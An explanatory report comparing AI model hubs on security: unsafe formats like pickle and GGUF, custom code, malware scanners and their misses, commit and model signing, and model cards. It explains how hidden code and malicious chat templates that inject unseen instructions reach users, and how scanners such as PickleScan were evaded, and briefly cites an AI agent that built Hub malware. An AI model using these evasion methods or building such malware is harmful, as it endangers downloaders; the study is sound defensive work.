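# How Hugging Face, ModelScope, Civitai, Kaggle and other model hubs compare on security

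## What a model hub is and what can go wrong on one

A model hub is a website or registry where people can download trained AI models. Many hubs also let anyone with an account upload them. The largest is Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3,273,389 public model repositories there in late November 2026. ModelScope and OpenCSG are large Chinese hubs. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, hosts models alongside datasets and competitions, and Civitai specialises in image generators. PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab offer far fewer models, mostly research ones. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists the 15 most popular hubs in July 2024, which ranged in size from 752,269 models on Hugging Face to 52 on PyTorch Hub.

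Each model has its own folder, called a repository. It holds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), a settings file, usually a documentation page called the model card, and sometimes Python code. Instead of a complete model, some repositories hold only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a new subject or style.

### From download to running program

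Weights do nothing until a program reads them and does arithmetic with them. Most users leave that to a library such as transformers, Hugging Face's Python package, which needs a single command. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library downloads the settings and the weights, picks the code that matches the model's design, and builds a model with random weights. It then replaces the random weights with the downloaded ones and puts the model on the processor.

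A stranger's code can run at two points in this sequence. One is when the weights file is read, if its format allows instructions. The other is when the model is built, if the code that defines it comes from the repository instead of the library. PyTorch Hub normally uses code from the repository. Its load command fetches a GitHub repository and runs the model-loading script inside, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes.

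### Harm to the downloader and harm to others

An attacker who hides instructions in a model's files harms the person who downloads it, because the instructions run on that person's computer with their access to documents, passwords and networks. Protection against this is called file safety. Zhao and colleagues ran a detector on a copy of Hugging Face for more than three months and found 91 malicious models among over 705,000, or roughly one in 7,700. The attacks included remote control of the victim's machine and theft of passwords from the browser. The count includes only attacks that the detector recognised.

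Other harm falls on people who may never have heard of the hub. A LoRA adapter trained on one woman's photographs lets its user make fake nude images of her. A language model stripped of its refusals can help a criminal break into someone else's network. In both cases, the files may be free of malware and do what the page promised. The relevant protection is content moderation, meaning a hub's rules on what users may make its models do and how it enforces them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Tags are a rough measure, since many people want an uncensored model for harmless reasons and an uploader with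 bad intentions can leave the tag off.

A hub can be strict about malicious code in model files but lax about what the models generate, or the reverse. A malware scanner doesn't check what pictures a model makes, and a moderator reading a model card won't notice a command hidden in the weights.

### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and for years it was the usual format for models made with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. It can save almost any object because a pickle file is a list of small instructions for rebuilding that object, where a simpler format would hold a table of values. Python follows the instructions in order when it opens the file and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the top item first. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains the dangerous sequence, which goes like this:

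1. An import instruction names a function in some Python module, and Python fetches the function and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack.
3. An instruction called REDUCE takes both off, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back.
4. The remaining instructions finish the object, and Python returns it to the program that opened the file.

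In an honest file, the function that a pickle file names does something routine, such as rebuilding a block of weights. But the format doesn't limit which function a file may name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. A pickle can only refer to functions already on the machine, but this is little protection because Python has a built-in function that executes any text as code, and the file can supply that text as the argument. Hugging Face's demonstration adds such a call to a harmless file. Opening the file prints the attacker's message and then returns the original data, so a victim would see a model that loads normally.

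A program can open pickles more safely with a restricted loader, which stops if a file tries to call a function that isn't on a permitted list. PyTorch has such a mode, and McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, noted that in early 2025 it was moving away from unrestricted loading as the default. However, restricted loaders also block some harmless models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, report that PickleBall, an experimental restricted loader, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. PyTorch's restricted mode also requires the user to get the code that defines the model separately, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that this code may be no more trustworthy than the pickle.

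Some new repositories still use pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Older repositories often keep a pickle copy of a model beside one in a safer format. *PickleBall* (2025), the paper describing the loader, reports 1.70 billion downloads a month for such mixed repositories. That number probably overstates the exposure, since the transformers library uses the safer copy when there is one.

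### Safetensors

The safer copy is usually in safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to contain no instructions. According to Hugging Face's description of the layout, the file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text notation, and describes each block of numbers that follows. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no entry that means "import this" or "call that", so an attacker can't use it to write a command that the loader would carry out.

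Two further limits prevent lesser attacks. The header may not exceed 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The loader also rejects any file whose declared blocks do not fill it exactly, so nobody can append a hidden program. Hugging Face and two partners, EleutherAI and Stability AI, paid for an outside audit before making the format their default. The auditors found imprecise wording in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that by April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face and other hubs.

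The guarantee covers only the weights file, though, not the rest of the repository. It also doesn't extend to every format that avoids pickle. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that save whole models as JSON descriptions. These descriptions have to name functions, which the loader turns back into working code, and an attacker could insert their own functions at that step. Safetensors avoids the problem because it stores only weights.

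### GGUF

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use a different format, GGUF. The llama.cpp project introduced it in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats. GGUF is meant to be convenient, with everything a program needs to load the model in one file. According to the specification, which Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces, a table of labelled entries at the front includes the model's architecture, author and licence. It is followed by a list of the blocks of weights, and then the weights.

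One of the labelled entries is usually a chat template. A language model takes a conversation in a particular layout, with markers showing where each speaker begins. The template is a short script that produces this layout before every reply, so a GGUF file does carry a small program. Düzgün explains that llama.cpp and similar software run the script in a restricted engine without Python, where the usual attacks on the operating system fail. A malicious template can still add text to the conversation that the user never sees, such as an instruction to recommend a certain command. Models in other formats also have chat templates, in a separate file.

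GGUF also lacks the exact-fit rule of safetensors. Software that loads a GGUF file reads only the parts that the header points to, so an attacker can append a program after the last block of weights. The appended program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it.

Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF secure in 2024, "as of current knowledge". Their test was whether loading the file can run injected code, and neither weakness changes the rating under that test. But the test was too narrow, and Düzgün found attackers using both weaknesses in November 2026.

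### Custom code

Some repositories openly contain programs. When researchers invent a new kind of layer, the standard libraries do not yet support it, so the repository has to include the Python code needed to run the model. The transformers library downloads this code and runs it with the user's own privileges, but only if the user sets an option named trust_remote_code. Hugging Face advises users to specify an exact version of the repository when they do this, because an author can change the code after a user has checked it.

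Malicious Python files in a model repository can do harm whatever format the weights are in. In November 2026 JFrog, a software-security company, caught an account that had published a fake Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The model's Python files stole login details before the library loading it had read any weights. The same account also published a second model that had no weights.

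*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the repositories with custom code on five hubs.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

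The bottom two hubs are at 100% because of how they load models. PyTorch Hub loads every model through a script, and the researchers included all of OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library. On the three big hubs, most models need no custom code, so a user who always refuses to run it can still use most of them.

### What scanners can detect

A scanner inspects uploaded files without running them. Hubs use three common kinds, and Hugging Face uses all of them.

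Antivirus software detects known malware by comparing files with signatures, which are patterns taken from that malware. It works on any type of file, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a check of every file whenever someone changes a repository. A pickle that calls an ordinary Python function with a harmful argument matches no such pattern, and according to Hugging Face's older documentation, its antivirus engine, ClamAV, does not cover pickle attacks. Cisco has since announced that it will supply Hugging Face with an updated ClamAV engine and purpose-built detection for model files, so the older documentation may now be too pessimistic.

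An import scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file, lists every function the file would import, and compares the list with functions known to be safe or dangerous. McRee tested ModelScan, a free tool that works from a list of dangerous functions, on a small model that judges the mood of a text. ModelScan found no issues. McRee then added a command that read the machine's Google Cloud credentials. The altered model still made its predictions, but ModelScan flagged the function that ran the command as critical. But a function's name does not reveal its purpose. Qin and colleagues note that the same function can rebuild a harmless model or serve an attack, so a short list of dangerous functions misses attacks and a long one raises false alarms. The scanner must also find every pickle that the loading program would open, including those packed inside archives.

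Outside companies' model scanners try to go further. JFrog's scanner parses the code in a model file and judges whether it is malicious, because such code often is not, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the product. Protect AI's Guardian checks for known attacks on pickle, Keras and other formats. In principle, these products can recognise what code does as well as what it imports. They cannot judge a format they do not support, so a result of "no issue" may mean only that the file's format is unsupported. Commercial products are also hard for outsiders to check.

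All three mainly scan model files. Siddiq and colleagues observe that such tools are not built to analyse the Python code elsewhere in a repository. None of them tests the text or images a model generates, so they do not help with content moderation.

### Four points of comparison

The hubs differ on four things that an outsider can check, at least in part:

- Formats: which file types a hub accepts or prefers, and whether custom code runs only after the user agrees.
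- Scanning: which files the hub inspects, with what tools, and whether a bad result leads to a warning or a block.
- Documentation: what an uploader must disclose about a model's origin, use, limits and licence. This helps with both kinds of harm, since a downloader and a moderator each need to know where a model came from.
- Moderation: what the hub forbids people to make or share, and how reliably it acts on its own rules.

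Scanning is the hardest of these to compare fairly, because most of the evidence comes from what hubs publish about themselves. Digregorio and colleagues list Kaggle as having "no explicit security measures documented", and Siddiq and colleagues found no documented malware scanning on OpenCSG. Siddiq and colleagues warn that they report only documented or observable behaviour, as of October 2025. A hub may scan without announcing it, or its public pages may be out of date. OpenCSG seems to be such a case, since *ShadowPickle* (2026), a paper on how attackers evade scanners, names it as a user of Gentel, a closed-source model scanner. The lack of documentation still matters, because users cannot act on scan results they cannot see, even if the hub does scan.

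Differences in security between hubs matter more if harmful uploads move from one hub to another. When a hub bans a kind of model or blocks unsafe files, uploaders may give up, or they may take the same files to the hub with the least enforcement. The files then remain available through a mirror, which is a copy of the model on another hub or under another account. This movement is called displacement, and determining whether it happens requires evidence of who moved what and when.

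## Who may publish on each hub and what they must document

It is easier to trace a model from one hub to another if uploaders have to prove who they are and state where the model came from. Hugging Face requires neither. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model*, made the first comparison of hubs on these points. They searched Google for model hubs, kept the eight that had a website and accessible documentation, and sorted them by who may publish:

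- Open hubs let anyone publish and review neither the uploader nor the model beforehand. Hugging Face was the only one.
- Gated hubs accept outside contributions, but staff first check each model against the hub's criteria. These were TensorFlow Hub, Model Zoo, PyTorch Hub, ONNX Model Zoo and Modelhub.
- Commercial hubs publish only what their own staff submit. These were NVIDIA NGC and MATLAB Model Hub.

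Jiang and colleagues expected the gated and commercial hubs to be safer because fewer people can alter a model there, but these hubs also offer fewer models. Modelhub had six at the time, while Hugging Face had 60,904. The researchers could not examine the security of the closed hubs from outside, so they did not test whether those hubs were safer.

### The hubs since 2022

Five of the eight hubs appear in the list of 15 leading hubs that Zhao and colleagues compiled in July 2024. Hugging Face had the most models, followed by Spark NLP (41,346), OpenCSG (26,187), Kaggle (5,932) and ModelScope (5,749). ModelZoo, OpenMMLab and ONNX Model Zoo each had between 1,700 and 3,300. NVIDIA NGC, MindSpore, WiseModel, PaddlePaddle, SwanHub, Liandanxia and PyTorch Hub each had fewer than 800. Civitai is not on the list, and neither is Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers.

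Open hubs are no longer rare. The table combines Siddiq and colleagues' findings from October 2025 with the 2022 classification of NVIDIA NGC.

| Hub | Who may publish | Review of the publisher or model |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Optional identity check for organisations; automated scans |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | Optional content moderation |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone, but see below | None automated |
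| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work a maintainer accepts | Human review of every contribution |
| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA staff (2022) | Internal criteria |

The two studies disagree about PyTorch Hub, which Jiang and colleagues classed as gated, but they may be describing different parts of it. The load command accepts any GitHub repository with the right script, so people can load models that nobody has approved. Staff approval would apply only to the official catalogue.

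Neither study covers Kaggle, Civitai or Ollama, so the evidence on who may publish is thinner for those three.

### What a verified badge certifies

Downloaders on an open hub have to judge the publisher for themselves. Siddiq and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. An attacker can add malicious code to a harmless model and publish it from a new account as an improved version, or break into a trusted account and change the model there.

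Hugging Face's verified badge helps protect against organisations being impersonated. Jiang and colleagues report that Hugging Face staff manually confirm that an organisation owns the web domain it submits, and that many organisations had not applied for a badge. An organisation without one can still link to a website and a GitHub account from its page, but an impostor could add the same links.

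The badge is not a security audit, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, and does not certify that anyone has examined the organisation's models. It also gives no protection against hijacking, because whoever takes over the account gets the badge too. Zhao and colleagues mention that an attacker can acquire a trusted name by using a leaked access token or by registering a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. Jiang and colleagues counted how many repositories each maintainer could change and found that a small group had access to a disproportionate number. They estimated that an attacker with one of those accounts could affect hundreds of models.

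Organisations can also make their own accounts less secure. If an organisation enters its domain name in its settings, anyone with a matching email address can join, according to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*. An attacker who controls a single company mailbox may then be able to become a member. They could do more harm as a writer than as a reader, because readers cannot change files directly.

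### Signed commits

Hugging Face stores models with Git, which records every change as a commit. Git controls who may upload to a repository, but it lets the uploader put any name on the commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who commits changes as Elon Musk. A badge on an account doesn't show who made a particular change, but a signature on the commit can.

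Publishers on Hugging Face can sign their commits to prove authorship, but they don't have to. To do so, a publisher creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the publisher's computer and signs the commits, and the publisher gives the public key to Hugging Face, which uses it to check the signatures. The email address on the key must match the one on the account. Hugging Face marks a signed commit "verified" if the signature is valid and "unverified" if it is not, and gives unsigned commits no mark.

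Publishers on Hugging Face signed very few of their commits in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits from that year, in about 100,000 repositories with at least five commits each. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of these commits, and only 296 of the signatures were valid. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them. For the same reason, people who download a repository may be unable to verify its signatures on their own machines. When a user raised this problem in a forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, the reply was that Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it.

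The same study suggests that requiring signatures gets publishers to sign and that a good tool helps them do it correctly, though the registries it compared also differ in other ways. Maven Central, a registry of Java software, has required signatures since 2005, and publishers there signed 97.1% of files in 2023. About a quarter of those signatures were invalid, mostly because of problems with the keys. Docker Hub, a registry of packaged software, leaves signing optional but has a dedicated tool for it. Publishers there signed only 1.0% of versions, but every signature was valid. Hugging Face had neither a signing requirement nor a good signing tool.

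### Signed models

A commercial hub has gone further. NVIDIA has signed every model of its own in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. It uses an open standard for signing models that NVIDIA, Google and the security company HiddenLayer helped to develop. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full release of the accompanying tool that April. The procedure covers the whole model instead of one commit:

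1. Before publication, NVIDIA computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. NVIDIA lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key.
3. The user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate.
4. The tool recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If anyone has altered a file since NVIDIA signed the manifest, the check fails.

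A hash on a hub's own page gives weaker protection than a publisher's signature. Jiang and colleagues warned that a rogue employee with access to a hub's servers could swap a model's files if nobody compares them with what the publisher uploaded. The same employee could presumably change the hash displayed next to the file, but could not forge a signature without the publisher's private key.

Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a hub's security controls do not automatically apply to files copied to a mirror or a company server. The publisher's signature can be copied with the file, so users can check it wherever they got the file.

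That only works if the person making the copy includes the signature and doesn't change the files. Compressing or retraining a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches. A valid signature also proves only where a model came from, and a publisher can sign a harmful model. Users also have to check the signature, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that doing so when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

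### What a model card must contain

According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, publishers do not have to write a model card, and those who do may leave out any of the parts Hugging Face recommends: a description of the model, its intended uses and limits, its training data and method, and its test results. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found in 2022 that TensorFlow Hub required documentation before a publisher could release a new model.

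A card can also start with a block of labelled fields that software can read. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes fields for the licence, the training datasets and the base model, which is the existing model the publisher used to make the new one. The base-model field is the most useful for tracing a model's origin, because Hugging Face uses it to link adapters, compressed versions and merged models to the models they were made from. Another optional tag, "not-for-all-audiences", puts a warning in front of the card. The base-model field and the warning tag both depend on the uploader's honesty, and someone re-uploading a banned model has good reason to leave them out.

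Jiang and colleagues checked 239 Hugging Face models for testable performance claims to measure how far a cautious downloader could rely on what publishers had written.

| Type of model | Examined | With a testable claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 160 | 136 | 85% |
| Object detection | 53 | 8 | 15% |
| Image classification | 26 | 4 | 15% |

They then ran the models with testable claims and failed to reproduce the stated performance of many. Some results were off by more than 5%, even for models from large companies such as Meta. This matters for security because a tampered model may perform worse than the original, and a downloader can notice the drop only if the published figure was right.

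Many software libraries fill in part of the card automatically when a user uploads a model, and such a library may have supplied the figures for sentiment analysis. The high share may therefore not mean that those publishers were more careful. The sample is also four years old and comes only from Hugging Face, so it cannot show which hub has the best documentation.

### One model on several hubs

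Z-Image-Turbo is a 6-billion-parameter image generator from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Anyone may copy it under its open licence, and many people have. The table shows what a downloader can learn about it on four hubs. The scanning entries for Hugging Face and ModelScope describe each hub's general practice in October 2025.

| Hub | Listed under | Version | Hash, format and scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Tongyi-MAI, the lab's account | Commit history | Scan result beside files |
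| ModelScope | Tongyi-MAI | Git history | No documented scan |
| Civitai | A user's compressed version | Published 28 November 2025, updated 15 December | Ten-character hash; "Verified: SafeTensor" |
| Ollama | "x" | Three tags, with age | File size for each tag |

Z-Image's publisher is easiest to identify on Hugging Face and ModelScope. DiffSynth-Studio's *Z-Image*, the documentation of a ModelScope project, loads the model under the name Tongyi-MAI, which Tongyi Lab also uses on Hugging Face. A matching name suggests the same publisher, but each hub assigns names separately, so someone else could have registered it first. Ollama lists the model under the account name "x", and only the description identifies Tongyi Lab as its source.

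According to Civitai's *Z-Image Turbo* (2025), the uploader halved the precision of the lab's weights, and so their size, to make the model run faster. The page credits the lab and links to the original. But the compressed file has a different hash from the lab's, so users cannot use the hash to confirm that one came from the other. They can only use it to check whether they have the same compressed file as someone else. Hubs also use different kinds of hash. Hugging Face's *Z-Image*, the repository for a related model, lists an eight-character "Xet hash" for individual files, which a user could not compare directly with Civitai's "AutoV2" hash.

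"Verified" means different things on different hubs. On Civitai it refers to the file format. On Hugging Face it can refer to an organisation's identity or to the signature on a commit, and a signed commit may contain somebody else's model. For example, SmoonHacker uploaded a lab's Z-Image-Turbo weights to *checkpoints* in a commit marked "verified". The-JDdev's mirror, *Z-Image-Turbo*, has the mark on its first commit, which Hugging Face seems to have created automatically with the repository, but not on the next commit, which contains the copied model. If Hugging Face now signs some commits itself, the mark is probably much more common than it was in 2023 and a weaker sign that the publisher took any care.

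Model cards can mislead in a similar way, because people copy them along with the files. A copy of *Z-Image-Turbo* under another Hugging Face account still welcomes readers to the "official repository". The copy on GitCode, a Chinese hub, has the same welcome in translation, though it is at least listed under an account called "Hugging Face mirror". An impostor could keep the welcome and choose an account name that looks like the lab's.

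Most people who download a Tongyi-MAI model may never visit the lab's own page. The lab's Hugging Face page lists 286,000 downloads for its own repository and 3.36 million, almost 12 times as many, for a version repackaged by another account, Comfy-Org. Those users could not tell from a badge on the lab's account whether Comfy-Org had changed the files.

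## Hugging Face: several scanners and what they miss

Downloaders who can't confirm where a file came from can still see whether a scanner has found a problem with it. Digregorio and colleagues compared Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub in 2025, and only Hugging Face had documented scanning. In September, Huang (2026) announced NVIDIA's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. If NVIDIA completes the purchase, it will take over this scanning system.

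### One upload and five checks

Suppose a user uploads a model that consists of a pickle file, a settings file and a Python script. Five checks follow:

1. ClamAV, the antivirus engine, scans every file. This can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face, and each file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge.
2. PickleScan, an open-source import scanner, checks the pickle file. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, describe the colours that Hugging Face used for the results. A function that can run any text as code got a red flag. Less suspicious imports, such as the PyTorch function that rebuilds a block of weights, got yellow, orange or grey.
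3. A secret scanner looks for passwords and access keys that the uploader has left in the files by mistake. This mainly protects the uploader, but it also makes accounts harder to hijack.
4. Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, checks the model files. It joined the system in October 2024, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025).
5. JFrog's scanner checks the model files too.

The Python script gets the least attention, since the last two scanners concentrate on model files.

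Hugging Face shows each scanner's result and an overall label, which is the most severe of those results. The overall label is "Unsafe" if one scanner returns "Unsafe" and the others find nothing, and "Safe" if none finds a problem. This rule lets one scanner catch what another misses, but any scanner's false alarm also carries over to the overall label.

Users can look up some results in more detail. Palo Alto Networks, whose website now carries reports with Protect AI's threat codes, has an October 2025 report on a small version of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba. The report rates the model "Suspicious" because code may run when someone loads it. It gives a threat code and a one-line description, but neither explains what the code would do if it ran.

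### Warnings and removals

According to Hugging Face's documentation, if a scan finds an unsafe file, a message warns visitors to the repository. The documentation doesn't mention automatically blocking downloads of flagged files. Hugging Face advises the owner to delete the file, after which the repository appears as safe again. Casey and colleagues looked up one malicious file that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, and found it on the hub, flagged for a dangerous import. Protect AI does offer automatic blocking, but to Guardian's own customers, such as companies that want to control what their staff download.

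A file with no badge is harder to interpret because the antivirus scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have failed. A cautious user can wait a few minutes for the scan to finish, but can't tell a failed scan from a slow one.

Hugging Face says it scans models to protect its users, because the hub has become a popular place to share models. Code inside model weights is often harmless, and blocking every file that contains it would remove many working models. That is a reason to warn people instead, but downloaders then have to decide what a warning means.

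### How much the scanners find

The published counts differ enormously, because the people counting looked for different things.

| Source | Examined | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to 1 April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | 3.7% |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | 14 malicious files | 0.11% |
| Zhao and colleagues, mid-2024 | 705,991 models | 91 malicious models | 0.013% |

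Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of models in those repositories and found 352,000 separate issues in 51,700 models. These models are not necessarily malicious, because Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code is for. Protect AI defends this policy by arguing that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The policy is reasonable for a bank that would rather reject a good model than run a bad one.

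Zhao and colleagues tried to count only attacks. Their detector, MalHug, extracts the code from a model file without running it and traces how data moves through it. Code that reads a password and then sends it over the network is probably stealing it, though reading a password or opening a network connection alone doesn't prove theft. MalHug also searches for the text of known malicious commands, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

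Their work also shows why a list of imports is weak evidence that a file is malicious. They found 4,639 uses of potentially dangerous functions in models and dataset-loading scripts. One function, getattr, accounted for 91.2% of these. It looks up part of a Python object by name, and Hugging Face labels it unsafe because an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues checked how the files used getattr and found no attacks.

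Of the 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle or a close relative. The other 15 used Lambda layers, parts of a Keras model that can hold any Python function. The researchers also found nine malicious dataset scripts, one of which stole logins from the Chrome browser. Some of the finds were experiments by other security researchers, which can be hard to distinguish from real attacks. One account labelled its ten models "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the models still connected to outside servers that could then take control of the machine.

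Casey and colleagues instead loaded each file in a sealed-off environment and recorded what it did. Their software flagged 86 files, and a manual check cleared 72. Nine of the remaining 14 opened a remote connection to the user's machine. The other five did something trivial, such as listing the files in a folder or printing "pwnd!", which suggests someone was practising.

### The 38% study

In March 2024, Casey and colleagues also examined the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and found 22,834 model files. Of these, 13,466 were in formats they considered unsafe because an attacker could use them to deliver code. Hugging Face had flagged 5,137 of those unsafe files, or 38%.

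A format is unsafe if it can carry an attack, but nearly all files in such formats contain an ordinary model. The researchers' own search for malicious behaviour found only 14 files. The 62% figure is therefore not the share of malware that the scanner missed, and a file that Hugging Face has not flagged is very probably harmless.

The unflagged files were in these formats:

| Format | Unflagged files |
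|---|---|
| PyTorch's usual pickle-based format | 3,160 |
| NumPy | 2,357 |
| ONNX | 1,919 |
| HDF5, mostly Keras models | 581 |
| Plain pickle, Joblib and TorchScript | 312 |

About half were NumPy or ONNX files, and Zhao and colleagues rate both formats as secure against hidden code. The two teams disagree partly because they count different things as attacks. Casey and colleagues put a command in an ONNX file's descriptive text, where it does nothing until the victim runs it separately, so an attacker would have to persuade the victim that this step was necessary.

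Casey and colleagues explain most of the gap by saying that the scanner flagged only pickle-based files. If so, it flagged about 60% of the pickle-based files in the sample and left almost 3,500 unflagged. That many unflagged files in the format the scanner was built for are more worrying than the headline figure. The study predates Guardian's arrival, so its figures describe an earlier version of the system.

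### A test with known files

Digregorio and colleagues tested the later system with files whose contents they knew. They had found three flaws in Keras and three in Skops, and they wrote one file to exploit each. They added five more Keras files for comparison. The harmful files only opened a command window, and Hugging Face gave permission for the uploads. The researchers did not disguise the attacks, and they waited to run the test until several weeks after the flaws became public, so a real attacker would probably have been harder to catch.

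ClamAV returned "No issue" for all eleven files, as the researchers expected of a general antivirus program. PickleScan returned "not a pickle" for all eleven. The table gives the other results.

| Test file | Contents | Protect AI | JFrog | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras flaw 1 | Harmful | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras flaw 2 | Harmful | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
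| Keras flaw 3 (Lambda layer, older format) | Harmful | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Lambda layer, newer format | Harmful | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops flaw 1 | Harmful | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops flaw 2 | Harmful | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops flaw 3 | Harmful | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Lambda layer, older format | Harmless | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
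| Lambda layer, newer format | Harmless | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, older format | Harmless | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| No Lambda layer, newer format | Harmless | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The system correctly labelled four of the seven harmful files and did better than any single scanner. Only Guardian caught the first Keras flaw, for instance, and only JFrog caught the harmful Lambda layers. Guardian had a head start because someone had reported that Keras flaw through Protect AI's bug bounty programme.

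The false alarms came from Lambda layers. Both companies' scanners flagged layers that did nothing, and JFrog's report described malicious code that wasn't there. Guardian also rated a harmless layer as more suspicious than a harmful one in the same format, so its warning did not depend on what the layer did. People who see many false warnings may stop reading them.

The worst result is that Hugging Face gave two harmful Skops files an overall label of "Safe" without checking them. No scanner on the hub supported the Skops format, but Guardian reported "No issue" when "not supported" would have been accurate. The gap is especially awkward for Hugging Face because it created Skops and promoted it as a secure way to share models.

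PickleScan gave the wrong result for the third Skops file, which was a pickle. The researchers uploaded the same file under several names, and the scanner recognised it with only some file extensions.

The developers of Keras and Skops have since fixed all six flaws, but the fixes protect only people who update, and many don't. In the three weeks after Keras released its first fix in March 2025, users downloaded two versions from 2023 about two million times. Scanning matters most for those users because their own software won't stop the attack.

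Eleven files are too few to estimate what share of real malware gets through, and most of them target Keras and Skops, which are much less common on the hub than PyTorch.

### How people read the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, of whom 53 had loaded or shared models. They didn't tell participants that the survey was about security, to avoid prompting them to think about it. They showed those 53 people short programs that load a model and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running each one.

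Two of the programs were identical except for a Keras setting called safe_mode. Turning it on raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8. The number of people worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8, four of whom were security specialists. A similar PyTorch setting, weights_only, raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Its name may be part of the reason, and some people may also have seen a risk in having to get the model's code separately.

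All three Keras flaws bypassed safe_mode, so the confidence in it was misplaced. When the researchers reported the third flaw, Google's security team replied that it no longer considered the setting reliable enough to count as a security boundary, though the Keras developers still fixed the flaw.

The researchers then asked about hubs that scan their models, with Hugging Face as the example. Of the 53 participants, 39 (74%) said that scanning would make them more comfortable loading a model. Some extra comfort is justified, since scanners do catch attacks. But no participant saw an actual "Safe" label, so the result reflects how they feel about scanning in general, not whether they would skip other precautions after seeing the label. The researchers recruited participants through social media and their own contacts, and describe the findings as indicative only.

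### Flaws in PickleScan

PickleScan can protect users only if it reads a file the way PyTorch will. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports three flaws that broke this rule or got around the list of dangerous functions:

- PickleScan trusted a file's extension over its contents, so it could apply the wrong kind of scan and fail. PyTorch looks at the contents and would load the file anyway.
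- PickleScan gave up on archives with a certain kind of error, which PyTorch ignores.
- PickleScan looked for the exact names of dangerous modules. If a file used something closely related to a listed module, the scanner rated it "suspicious" when it should have been "dangerous".

JFrog reported the three flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's developers fixed them that September. Each had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. JFrog sells a rival scanner, so it has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of a free one, but it published working demonstrations and the developers accepted the findings.

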